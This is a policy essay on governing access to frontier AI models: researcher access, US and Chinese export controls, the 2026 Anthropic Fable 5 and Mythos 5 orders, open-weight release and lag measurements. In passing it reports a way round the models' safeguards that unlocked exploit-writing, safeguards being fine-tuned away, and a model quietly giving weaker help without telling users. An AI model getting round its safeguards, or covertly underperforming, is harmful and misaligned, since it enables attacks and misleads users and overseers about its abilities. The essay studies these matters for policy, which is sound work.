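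The handcuffs analogy works for tools that depend on authority or large collections of data. It works less well for a model that finds software flaws, since a volunteer who maintains a widely used program could benefit from it as much as a large company does. Shevlane's point about regulation is stronger, but it shows only that a government could supervise these decisions. Anthropic's rules let it withdraw access "in our sole discretion", and a rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, but to the same company. The proposal for controlling dangerous biological data would give scientists an independent appeal, and AI companies could offer their customers the same. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane suggests letting a neutral third party decide which uses to permit.

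A government can also use the company's control for purposes that the users never agreed to, so the ability to revoke access protects people only if whoever holds it uses it well. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when Anthropic restricted its models after a US order in June 2026, the European Union's cybersecurity agency lost its access while some early testers, including Cisco, kept theirs.

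### What outside researchers lose

Many kinds of research need more than a model's answers. Someone studying how a model represents an idea needs to see the calculations inside it, and someone testing whether its safeguards survive fine-tuning needs to fine-tune it. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, reviewed earlier studies and interviewed AI researchers about the access they needed. They found that research was often limited by a lack of access to relevant models, and that the access required varied greatly between fields. They recommend a separate interface for researchers that would give each project only the access it needs.

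Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) argue in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* that if today's models are fairly safe and later ones won't be, now is the time to do the research, and refusing access could make the later models more dangerous. They also warn that too much access can spread a model irreversibly, and admit that there is little evidence on how much any particular kind of access helps either researchers or wrongdoers. They want developers to test models under several kinds of access before offering that access, and to publish their criteria for granting and withdrawing each kind.

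Developers can let researchers look inside a model without giving them the weights. A researcher could send the developer a program to run on the model and get the results back, much as health researchers analyse patient records they can't take away. Developers could also offer access to versions saved at different stages of training, so that outsiders could study how an ability emerged. But detailed results can help someone reproduce the model, and a developer that checks every request can turn down research that might embarrass it.

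Outsiders also need to know when a developer has interfered with a model's answers. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's explanation that Fable 5 would give less effective help with some kinds of AI development, without telling the user. Anthropic wanted to avoid helping people build competing models. But a researcher who got a poor answer couldn't tell whether the model lacked the ability or Anthropic had held it back, and so couldn't measure what the model could do. As with the missing payphone in Tien's example, people couldn't argue with a decision they didn't know anyone had made. For Fable 5.2, Anthropic says it limited the improvement of certain AI research skills during training, leaving them at roughly the level of Opus 5.5, a claim outsiders can at least test.

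## Export controls on AI models in the United States and China

Export law lets a government overrule a developer's choice of customers. An export control requires a company to get a licence before it sends a listed item to certain countries or people. Officials can grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions, and a company that exports without a licence faces punishment. The United States wrote its first export control on AI models in January 2025 but never enforced it. It first restricted particular models in June 2026, and China proposed its own controls that October.

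### What it means to export a model

An AI model can leave a country in several ways that are harder to see than a shipment of physical goods. Suppose an American developer keeps its model's weights on a server in Virginia. If it sends them to a customer in France, it has plainly exported them. If it copies them to its own data centre in Frankfurt, they have also left the country, although nobody outside the company has them. If it posts them on a public website, anyone in the world can copy them, but American export rules generally don't cover information that is already public. If a customer in Paris sends a question to the server in Virginia, only the answer crosses the border, and it is much less clear whether the developer has exported the model.

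Under American rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". For example, a laboratory in San Francisco that shows a controlled design to a Canadian engineer has exported it to Canada. The rule does not apply to permanent residents or people with protection as refugees. It makes sense for knowledge, which people can take home in their heads, but it is awkward for AI laboratories, which employ many researchers from abroad.

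### The 2025 rule on model weights

In its last days in January 2025, the Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Most of the rule dealt with chips, but it also created the first American export control on model weights. The control applied to models trained with at least 10^26 operations, unless the developer had published the weights. Developers needed a licence to send such weights anywhere, and officials would normally refuse licences for destinations outside a short list of allied countries. The National Law Review notes that the rule also covered weights trained abroad in data centres built around American AI chips. A company in the Gulf could therefore have needed American permission to export a model it had trained itself.

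The rule had two important exemptions. Published weights needed no licence, because officials judged that for now the benefits of open models outweighed the risks. Closed models weaker than the best open one were also exempt, since a foreign buyer who was refused a licence could download a better open model.

The second exemption made no practical difference at first. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, one of the strongest open models of the time, had taken about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, well below the threshold. But the exemption would have loosened the licence requirement for American companies whenever anyone, including a Chinese laboratory, published a model above the threshold.

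Companies were supposed to comply from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced in a press release that it was rescinding the rule, and it told officials not to enforce it. The full text was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in July 2026, according to the National Law Review, although many accounts since the announcement have treated the rule as gone. The Commerce Department's regulatory plan promised a replacement that "will formally rescind" it.

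The National Law Review argues that officials could have revived the control on weights without a new rule or any notice. This may be a little too strong, because in May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the announcement of non-enforcement was itself a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress. If so, a decision to resume enforcement might have to go to Congress too. Either way, a developer planning to put weights in a foreign data centre had to consider a prohibition that remained in the regulations but was not being enforced.

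### The letter of 12 June 2026

Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter ordering the company to get a licence before exporting either model to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Export lawyers call this an "is-informed" letter, because the government uses it to inform one company that it needs a licence for something the published rules may allow without one.

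The law firm Mayer Brown's analysis of the order, published on Mondaq, cites public reports that an American company had alerted senior officials to a way around the models' safeguards. Researchers had apparently used this method to access the models' full ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

The Commerce Department relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

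Mayer Brown raises three difficulties with this. One is that the Act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter didn't identify that item. The 2025 rule had covered weights, but no earlier control had treated the model itself as the controlled technology.

The letter also treated answering questions over the internet as an export, which raises the same doubts about the department's authority as its later rule on rented chips. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department's export bureau had advised that remote use of software wasn't an export so long as customers didn't receive the technology or source code. The department could reply that those opinions concerned ordinary cloud software, whereas a model that writes working exploits delivers something dangerous in its answers. Mayer Brown similarly suggests that officials wanted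 to stop these particular outputs and weren't claiming authority over AI models in general.

The last difficulty is how widely the letter applies. The firm accepts that the public evidence supports a risk of misuse by foreign military intelligence, but it knows of no precedent for using that risk to require licences for every foreigner in the world. A Chinese agency could use a front company in Canada, but it could also use one in Delaware or an American's stolen password, and the letter's requirements did not cover those routes.

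Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, asked a court to set the order aside, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. Such cases are hard to bring because the 2018 Act exempts most export-control decisions from the usual law on public notice and judicial review.

### Why Anthropic switched the models off for everyone

The letter applied only to foreign persons, but Anthropic disabled the two models for all users. The company said it couldn't block foreigners alone at such short notice. (The report that Cisco and some other early testers still had access to Mythos suggests that the shutdown wasn't quite complete.)

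Like most online services, Anthropic would know an account's email address, payment details and roughly where its requests came from, but none of these reveals citizenship. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed a French engineer in Boston, and a business account might cover thousands of employees whose nationalities only their employer knew. To comply precisely, the company would have had to check every user's immigration status, and any mistake could have broken the law.

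Lutnick's second letter, on 26 June, avoided much of this problem. It exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic said the government had approved Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The company could comply with this version of the order because it could easily grant or refuse access to whole organisations. The second letter did not restore access to Fable 5, which returned with additional safeguards on 1 July, after being unavailable for 19 days.

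When officials demand a distinction that a company's software can't make, the company has to either break the order or cut off people it was never meant to affect. Fable's American customers lost access to a legal product for 19 days because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreign nationals. If Anthropic had already verified its users' nationalities, it could have kept serving the Americans, but every user would have had to hand over identity documents, even for help with a spreadsheet. That requirement is easier to justify for a stronger model with fewer users. Anthropic's programme for security professionals already checks identities, though mainly to establish who the users are and what work they do.

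### China's draft of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries issued Announcement 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Twenty-three of them concern AI. According to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, six of these 23 would be banned from export and 17 would need a licence.

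The outright bans would cover AI that writes malicious code and keeps changing it to escape detection, if it could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. They would also cover high-performance agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) used in the same settings. Exporters would need a licence for technology that finds software flaws, certain chip designs, and methods for running clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists these along with less obvious items, such as tools for translating China's minority languages and detectors of AI-generated fakes, which forgers could use to test their work.

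Two of the entries depend on a model's training data. Chinese law uses "core data" for information that bears on national security and the foundations of the economy, and "important data" for the level below. A developer couldn't export a model offered as a service if it was trained on core data, and would need a licence if it was trained on important data. These rules would apply even if the data themselves never left China. A model would be exempt if important data made up no more than 0.1% of its training data, the developer took security measures, the model didn't reproduce the data, and the data hadn't substantially improved the model's core research abilities in the field concerned.

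The most far-reaching entry concerns the core technology of large models, which includes weights, source code, architecture and methods of training. An exporter would need a licence if the model met any one of three conditions:

- training took at least 10^26 operations;
- the model has at least 2 trillion weights;
- the model ranks among the world's top ten at the time of export.

The newsletter ChinaTalk (2026) divides the AI proposals into those that mainly protect intellectual property and those that mainly protect the state, and puts the controls on large models in the first group. Stopping misuse is therefore only part of the purpose, and a government that wants to keep a commercial lead has reason to control harmless models as well as dangerous ones.

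### Which models the thresholds would catch

The threshold of 10^26 operations is the same as in the 2025 American rule, but as of 20 October no released Chinese model was thought to have reached it. ChinaTalk cites estimates from Epoch AI that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. Four Chinese models do exceed 2 trillion weights, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0.

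A model can pass one test and fall far short of the other because many Chinese developers use a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the model works on each token. Another of the four is Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. As its name indicates, it has 2.4 trillion weights, of which 95 billion are active at a time. Only the active weights count towards the usual estimate of training compute, so the number of training tokens needed to reach the threshold is

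10^26 / (6 × 9.5 × 10^10) ≈ 1.8 × 10^14

That is about 175 trillion tokens, about 12 times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. If all 2.4 trillion weights were active, about 7 trillion tokens would be enough. A threshold on operations alone would therefore miss large models trained efficiently, which is probably why the ministries added a threshold on size. Developers can stay under the size threshold by building models with 1.9 trillion weights.

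Kimi K3 might meet the third condition as well as the second. In July it topped a major coding leaderboard, ahead of Fable 5. But the draft wouldn't restrict weights that Moonshot has already published, because it excludes technology that has entered the public domain. The company would still need a licence to export K3's private training code.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 is harder to classify. It falls below both numerical thresholds, but American government evaluators called it "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" when it came out. They also judged it roughly equal to an American model released about six months earlier, so it might not make a top ten that included closed models. The draft doesn't name a ranking body, but it mentions overall performance, specialised abilities, safety, training efficiency and global usage. ChinaTalk thinks a top-ten place on any one of these might be enough,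 in which case a cheap model could qualify through popularity alone.

Whether a model meets the third condition can also change because of events outside the developer's control. A model ranked ninth this month needs a licence, but it may not need one next month if American companies release three better models. This keeps the rule up to date as models improve, but a company negotiating a long contract can't know whether the contract will need approval at the time of delivery.

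### Services, copies and registration

China's commerce ministry dealt with remote use more directly than its American counterpart had. A spokesman told reporters that the test was whether restricted technology moved out of China, in answers reprinted by the technology site IT之家 in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). Selling access to a restricted model through an app, a web page or a programming interface wouldn't count as exporting it. Installing the model abroad would, even in the developer's own data centre, although the developer could get an automatic licence for an installation there.

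The table compares this with the two American measures.

| What the developer does | US weights rule, January 2025 | US letter, June 2026 | Chinese draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers a foreign customer's requests from servers at home | Not covered | Licence needed | Not covered |
| Copies the weights to its own data centre abroad | Licence needed, with exceptions for allies | Licence needed | Automatic licence available |
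| Gives a foreign customer the weights privately | Licence needed, with exceptions for allies | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Publishes the weights | Exempt | Didn't arise, since Anthropic keeps its weights private | Automatic licence available; weights already public not covered |

A Chinese developer can apply these distinctions without knowing its customers' nationalities, because it always knows whether it is sending an answer or a file. The ministry would also exempt "lightweight" versions that run on a phone or computer, but it does not define the term. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warns companies not to assume that calling a model "on-device" is enough to exempt it. The definition also matters for safety, because a small copy may keep some of the abilities that made the original worth restricting.

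The bans and licences are only proposals, but a duty to register took effect on the day of the announcement. Until the final catalogue comes into force, a company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology to a foreign entity, licenses the technology for use abroad, or lets a foreign entity take control of it. The duty also covers exports that had already begun. ChinaTalk traces the rule on foreign control to Meta's attempt to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. Chinese authorities had the deal reversed after a security review, and they could stop a similar deal in future under export law.

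Registration gives the ministry a record of who is exporting what before it settles the final rules, but it is not a request for permission. The form also covers exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open release. It is still unclear whether a developer must register before posting a new model's weights online.

### What developers did next

The ministries stopped taking comments on 15 November. Soon afterwards, the state newspaper *Global Times* defended the proposals in *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China*, calling the revision routine and saying that most AI technology would remain free to export. The changes still appeared to be proposals on 3 December, when Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) described them as such.

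By then, developers had begun to limit what they released. The Bloomberg journalists Ding and Anderson reported in mid-November that Alibaba had launched the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Tencent had reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot had done much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Not all of this can be credited to the draft. In October the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used a DeepSeek model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries, and in November Tencent's chief AI scientist said models were becoming good enough at hacking to do real harm. Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned affected organisations about flaws before it published GLM-5.3 in August, two months ahead of the announcement. Alibaba may also have commercial reasons to sell access to its best model instead of giving it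 away.

Removing a model's hacking skills may keep it clear of the entries on malicious code and software flaws, but it doesn't avoid the entry on large models, because a harmless model with 2 trillion weights is still over the threshold. A company can avoid that entry by keeping the model on servers in China and selling access to it, as long as it doesn't transfer the underlying technology in some other way.

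ChinaTalk had pointed out an opposing incentive for companies with large unreleased models to publish them before the rules became final, because the controls wouldn't apply to public technology. Alibaba's decision suggests that this incentive wasn't strong enough to persuade every company.

### How each government treats publication

There are good reasons not to apply export controls to published weights. Once anyone can download a file, requiring a licence to export it burdens honest companies without stopping anyone else. In the United States, a ban would also face the free-speech arguments that encryption programmers raised in the 1990s. These reasons don't all apply before publication, when the developer has the only copy and a government could still prevent it from spreading.

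Under the 2025 American rule, a developer who wanted to give the weights of a powerful model to one vetted hospital in Brazil would have needed a licence and would probably not have got one. The developer could have published the same weights for everyone, including the hospital, without a licence. This is the wrong way round for preventing misuse, because a developer can monitor one hospital but not everyone who downloads published weights. The rule gave developers a reason to publish, though probably a weak one for the leading American laboratories, since few companies would publish a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars just to avoid paperwork. It would have mattered more to a company already undecided about open release.

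The June letter created a similar problem in a different way. It restricted a service whose provider could filter requests and close accounts, while foreigners could still download open models that nobody could switch off. It also gave foreign customers a reason to prefer open models.

China's draft export controls make selling access the easiest option and don't penalise open release much. A developer about to publish a restricted model would apparently need a licence, but the ministry says it would grant one as soon as the developer filed. This wouldn't keep models from spreading, but officials would learn of each release and could later stop granting licences automatically. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) cites the analyst Alex Colville's doubts about what immediate clearance will mean in practice. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke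 takes a similar view of the draft as a whole in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, arguing that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply of open models but isn't doing so.

### Governing by unpublished letter

The Commerce Department never published its June letters in the Federal Register, where the American government prints its rules. The public learned about them from Anthropic, journalists and law firms.

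There was a serious case for acting quickly. Fable 5 was already on sale when officials heard that somebody had found a way past its safeguards. If the warning was right, any customer might have been able to produce working attacks on hospitals or power companies. A public consultation would have left the model available for months, while a letter to the company took effect almost at once.

Speed doesn't explain the secrecy, though. The department could have published the order and its legal basis without describing the way around the safeguards. Because it didn't, other developers couldn't tell which abilities would bring them a similar letter, and customers had no official text to challenge. They also couldn't look up which parts of the order still applied. According to a headline in *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a trade bulletin from 深圳市商务发展促进中心, a government office in Shenzhen, the department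 had withdrawn the order by early July. Mythos was still limited to approved American institutions later that month, but the Federal Register didn't show whether the government required this or Anthropic had chosen it.

A letter to one company can also influence others. On 26 June OpenAI said that, at the government's request, it was offering its next models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The National Law Review adds that OpenAI reportedly let the government approve certain customers. OpenAI called the arrangement short-term. It may have been a sensible precaution, but no published rule required it, and OpenAI wasn't in a strong position to refuse because a rival had just lost the ability to offer its main product to foreign users.

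According to the National Law Review, American restrictions generally take effect instantly and end slowly or only after a lawsuit. One of its examples fits this pattern well. In February 2026 a presidential directive ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and a court suspended parts of the government's action a month later. Other examples fit less well. In April 2025 the government sent a private letter that stopped Nvidia from selling one of its chips to China, then reversed its position about three months later without a court order. Fable became available again in less than three weeks. The government can evidently lift restrictions quickly when it wants to, but those affected have little means of making it do so, short of a lawsuit.

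China's ministries published their thresholds and gave people a month to comment, which is an advantage over a private letter. But they imposed the registration duty without waiting for comments and reserved the power to add further cases by notice. Companies also can't tell from the draft who will decide the global top ten.

Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could describe the technical features that concern it and publish a control in the temporary category its regulations already have for new technologies. This would work alongside emergency letters if each letter expired after, say, two weeks unless the department published the letter's terms and the reasons for it, leaving out details that would help an attacker. In June, officials chose trusted partners and wrote a second letter within two weeks, so they probably could have published the first letter in that time.

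## Open-weight release and the limits it sets

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, neither the developer nor a government can get them back. Account checks, filters and export licences for a hosted model therefore protect against its dangerous abilities only until someone publishes the weights of a model with the same abilities.

### What publication changes

The UK's AI Security Institute explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer who publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor how people use the model, improve its safeguards or withdraw it. People can copy the file, pass it on and run it on machines that nobody else can see. They can also train away its safeguards. If the developer later publishes a safer version, a criminal has no reason to download it.

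Honest users benefit from the same permanence. A hospital that builds a tool on an open-weight model can keep patients' data on its own computers and adapt the model to its work, and the developer can't change or discontinue the hospital's copy.

In *Import AI 465*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) argues that most AI policy assumes a small number of companies whose platforms can be controlled. He says that publishing the weights of a model like Moonshot's Kimi K3 completely changes this. Anthropic sells closed models, so Clark has an interest in the matter, but he is right that rules for platforms can't be enforced on private copies.

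The largest open models are hard to run at home, which leaves some control over who uses them. The full version of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 has 753 billion weights and takes up 1.51 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). Even compressed to one byte per weight, it needs at least ten chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Many people will therefore use such a model through a hosting company, which can check its customers. But a customer who dislikes those checks can find another host, or rent ten chips for about $20 an hour if each costs $2 an hour.

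Researchers have had limited success in making weights that resist alteration. In 2024 Tamirisa and colleagues reported safeguards that survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, but later that year Qi and colleagues showed that small changes to the attack could defeat them. Filtering the training data has held up for longer, though only against attacks that require few resources. AISI concludes that no current approach guarantees safety, but several together could meaningfully reduce the risk.

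### Weights, code, data and licences

Developers of "open" models may publish the weights, the training code, the training data or some combination of these. Someone who has only the code and data must still pay to train the model. Most open-weight developers publish the weights without the data. That gives a misuser nearly everything they need, but researchers still can't check whether the model memorised an answer or worked it out.

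Developers often attach a licence to the weights. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3's licence lets people use, alter and share the model, but that some companies selling access to it need a separate agreement with Moonshot. Products that exceed a certain number of users or level of revenue must also carry its branding. These conditions don't apply to internal use, so a gang running the model on its own machines wouldn't break them. Even a licence that forbade hacking would mainly affect companies that Moonshot could find and sue.

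Suing may be difficult too. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, summarising an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, says that ordinary open-source licences rely on copyright, but lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers weights. Developers are still adding conditions to their licences. Alibaba allows almost any use of a Qwen model with 27 billion weights but limits commercial use of the version with 2.4 trillion.

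### How long open models take to catch up

Keeping the best models closed delays misuse until an open model can do the same things. Several organisations have measured this delay, and their estimates differ even for a single model. DeepSeek's own results for V4 Pro, an open-weight model from spring 2026, suggest it was about two months behind the best American models. AISI found it five months behind on short hacking tasks and more than seven on a long simulated attack. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, put it about eight months behind overall.

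Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. CAISI committed to its tests in advance, including two that weren't public. On one public mathematics test, V4 Pro scored 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. A developer can tune a model to a public test, and a test can't show which model is best if every good model scores close to 100%. DeepSeek's comparison probably made its model look closer to the leaders than it was.

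A lag of eight months can also hide a large difference in ability. CAISI gave GPT-5.5 an overall score of 1,260 and V4 Pro 800, on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5's odds are therefore higher by a factor of

10^(460/400) ≈ 14

On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

Epoch AI measures general ability with an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model wasn't significantly better. The average lag was four months, up from three months in the period from January 2023 to October 2025.

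This is a generous definition of catching up. Epoch estimated the uncertainty by resampling the benchmark scores, and counted an open model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. If Epoch had required the best estimate of the open model's score to be higher, the lag would have been six months. Epoch thinks the true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and leading companies don't always release their best models.

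AISI's figure of four to seven months covers only hacking. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it matched the older Opus 4.5, released just under seven months before it. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulations than short tasks. AISI had previously measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

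CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also found that the model matched Opus 4.6 at hacking but was closer overall to GPT-5.2, from six months earlier. GLM-5.2 was therefore nearer to the leading models in hacking than in general ability, contrary to the hope that dangerous skills would arrive last.

But GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. In July, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of the network attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On a separate test with 41 flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run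 code of its choice, while the strongest models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

The table includes two newer figures. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch's index of hacking ability, and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses a general index from the company Artificial Analysis.

| Source | Open model | What the tests cover | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
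| Epoch AI | The best on each day, January to May 2026 | General ability | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter definition |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months on short tasks, nearly 7 on a long attack |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, with some private tests | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General ability and hacking | About 6 months overall, 4 for hacking |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
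| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 64 days at release, 93 by 3 December |

Raschka's two figures show that the measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model, so a figure taken on release day is lower than an average over several months. The lag also depends on the developer's nationality. The best American open model in early December, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

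It isn't clear whether the gap between open and closed models is closing. Epoch's average gap has grown slightly, while AISI's has shrunk. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, think the gap moves in cycles. A closed laboratory discovers something, such as training models to reason, and jumps ahead until others work out its method or distil its models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues report that open models have taken half as long to catch up in each new era as in the one before. This trend is weak support for a forecast because it covers three eras and uses benchmarks chosen partly by taste.

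### What the lag means for a restriction

Restricting access to a model can delay foreigners from getting similar abilities by only a few months. An American order restricted foreigners' access to Fable 5, and less than five months later, on 4 November, Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored higher on Artificial Analysis's index. Even if the order had stayed in force, foreigners could by then have downloaded a model with at least the same general ability.

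They might not have got the ability that alarmed American officials, though. Moonshot had reduced the model's hacking skills before release, and the index doesn't measure those separately. The lag can be two months in general but much longer for a particular dangerous skill, provided that developers remove that skill and nobody restores it.

For some attackers the delay is shorter than these measurements imply. CAISI turned off the closed models' outer safeguards to test their capabilities, but ordinary customers can't do that. GLM-5.2 didn't refuse any of CAISI's ten exploit-writing tests, even with its own safeguards in place. An attacker whom OpenAI or Anthropic would refuse may therefore get more help from an open model that is months behind. The open model may also be cheaper. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4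 Pro.

### Marginal risk

These measurements show when an open model reaches a given level, but not how much harm its release would add. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues call this added harm marginal risk. They propose testing for it by comparing what people could do with the open model to what they could already do with closed models, search engines and other existing tools.

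An assessor starts with a specific threat, such as a criminal sending personalised scam emails to pensioners. She then asks how common such scams already are, how well existing defences stop them, what the open model adds, and how easily the defences could adapt. She states her assumptions so that critics can see where they disagree. If email filters catch the new scams as well as the old ones, the marginal risk may be small even though the model writes convincing scams.

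The test is most useful for checking alarming claims that lack a comparison. A model that explains how a dangerous virus spreads adds little if a textbook explains the same thing. A better experiment compares people who have the model and the internet with people who have only the internet. RAND did this in a study published in January 2024 and found no significant difference in how workable the groups' plans for a biological attack were. That result applies to the models of the time, not necessarily to today's.

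The test can also provide a reason not to release a model's weights. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open image generators had made it easier to create sexual images of real people without their consent, and that existing defences against this harm were poor.

One objection to comparing each release with the best open model is that small increases in risk can add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials block a release only if it raises a novice's chance of carrying out some attack by more than five percentage points over the best open model. Ten successive releases could each pass by raising the chance four points. Together they would raise it 40 points, an increase officials would have blocked in a single release. Developers can't withdraw the earlier releases, so each one becomes part of the baseline for the next.

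Closed developers can lower their standards in the same way. In its April 2025 safety framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Officials could measure every release against what people could do on a fixed date, such as 1 January 2026. This would reveal the build-up, but refusing the tenth release would prevent only the last four points, and the developer could fairly complain that the first nine had caused most of the danger. Marginal risk is a good measure of what one refusal would achieve. To stop the build-up, a government would also need a limit for the whole field, and would have to set it before open models reached it.

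### The dispute over publishing weights

Lawrence Lessig, the theorist of architectural regulation, founded Creative Commons and has long supported free software, but he opposes publishing the most capable models. In *Not all AI Models should be Freely Available, Argues a Legal Scholar*, a summary of his 2024 article in The Economist, he says the benefit of open weights must be weighed against "the enormous risk of misuse" and that at some point the risk is clearly too great.

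In Transformer's *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*, Lessig compares an open-weight model to a bomb that its maker gives away with no sure way to defuse it. He rejects the argument that openness will make AI safer because it made software safer, pointing out that nobody proposed preventing nuclear war by giving every country a bomb. He accepts that the models of the time were unlikely to pose a significant risk, and that open models might be the only way for poorer countries to get AI. He would worry less if chips had a switch to stop dangerous models, if people couldn't remove safeguards, and if researchers knew more about controlling AI.

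Lessig is right that supporting Linux doesn't commit anyone to publishing everything. But his nuclear comparison works less well for hacking, where defenders can use the same model. When Hugging Face came under attack, safeguards in closed models blocked its requests for help with the response, according to @IT. Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM instead.

The technology industry mostly opposed restricting open models in July 2026. After Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the White House accused Chinese companies of improper distillation and suggested that it might bar American firms from using Chinese models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted an open letter against restricting open models, with signatories including Microsoft, IBM, Dell, Hugging Face and Mistral. Google and OpenAI joined a day later, and 235 companies had signed by the end of the week. Anthropic was not among the early signatories.

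Most of the large backers have business interests in open models, as The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* explains. Microsoft and Google sell access to the models, Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and many signatories would like to weaken Anthropic and OpenAI. The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for limits on Chinese open models, although OpenAI had signed. Both companies face pressure from cheaper Chinese rivals, so each side has financial interests, and these don't settle who is right.

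A better reason to doubt the proposed ban is that criminals could still download Kimi K3 if American companies stopped using it. A ban might protect those companies from hidden flaws in the model, or protect American developers from competition, but it would do almost nothing to prevent misuse. The White House reportedly preferred to ban particular models, which would harm lawful users less but have the same weakness.

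Open weights let safety researchers repeat an experiment later on exactly the same version of a model. AISI says some of its safety research requires access to a model's weights. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, so it could test the model without depending on Z.ai.

This interest is partly compatible with Lessig's position. Much research on how models work can use smaller or older ones, but some behaviour may appear only in the largest. Anyone who wants to keep the largest models closed should therefore offer researchers another way to study them, such as the separate interface that Bucknall and Trager recommend.

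### Whether the June restrictions moved users to open models

The American order of June 2026 gave foreign customers a reason to prefer models that the US government can't switch off. Dawn reports growing interest in open models after the order, and quotes the co-founder of a music start-up who began to see them as an alternative when Fable 5 became unavailable. It also reports that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, fell from 55% to 33% between January and June.

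Most of that fall can't have been a response to an order issued on 12 June. Fable 5 had also been on sale for only three days, so few customers depended on it. Even a sudden change in late June would be hard to interpret, because Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June and many people would have tried it anyway. The move towards Chinese models on OpenRouter had started much earlier. @IT reports that their share of business use was 4.5% in early 2025 and 63% in the first week of July 2026.

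The fall in the three American companies' share of OpenRouter traffic doesn't necessarily mean that their models were used less. If total traffic grew by more than two-thirds between January and June, the companies handled more traffic in June than in January.

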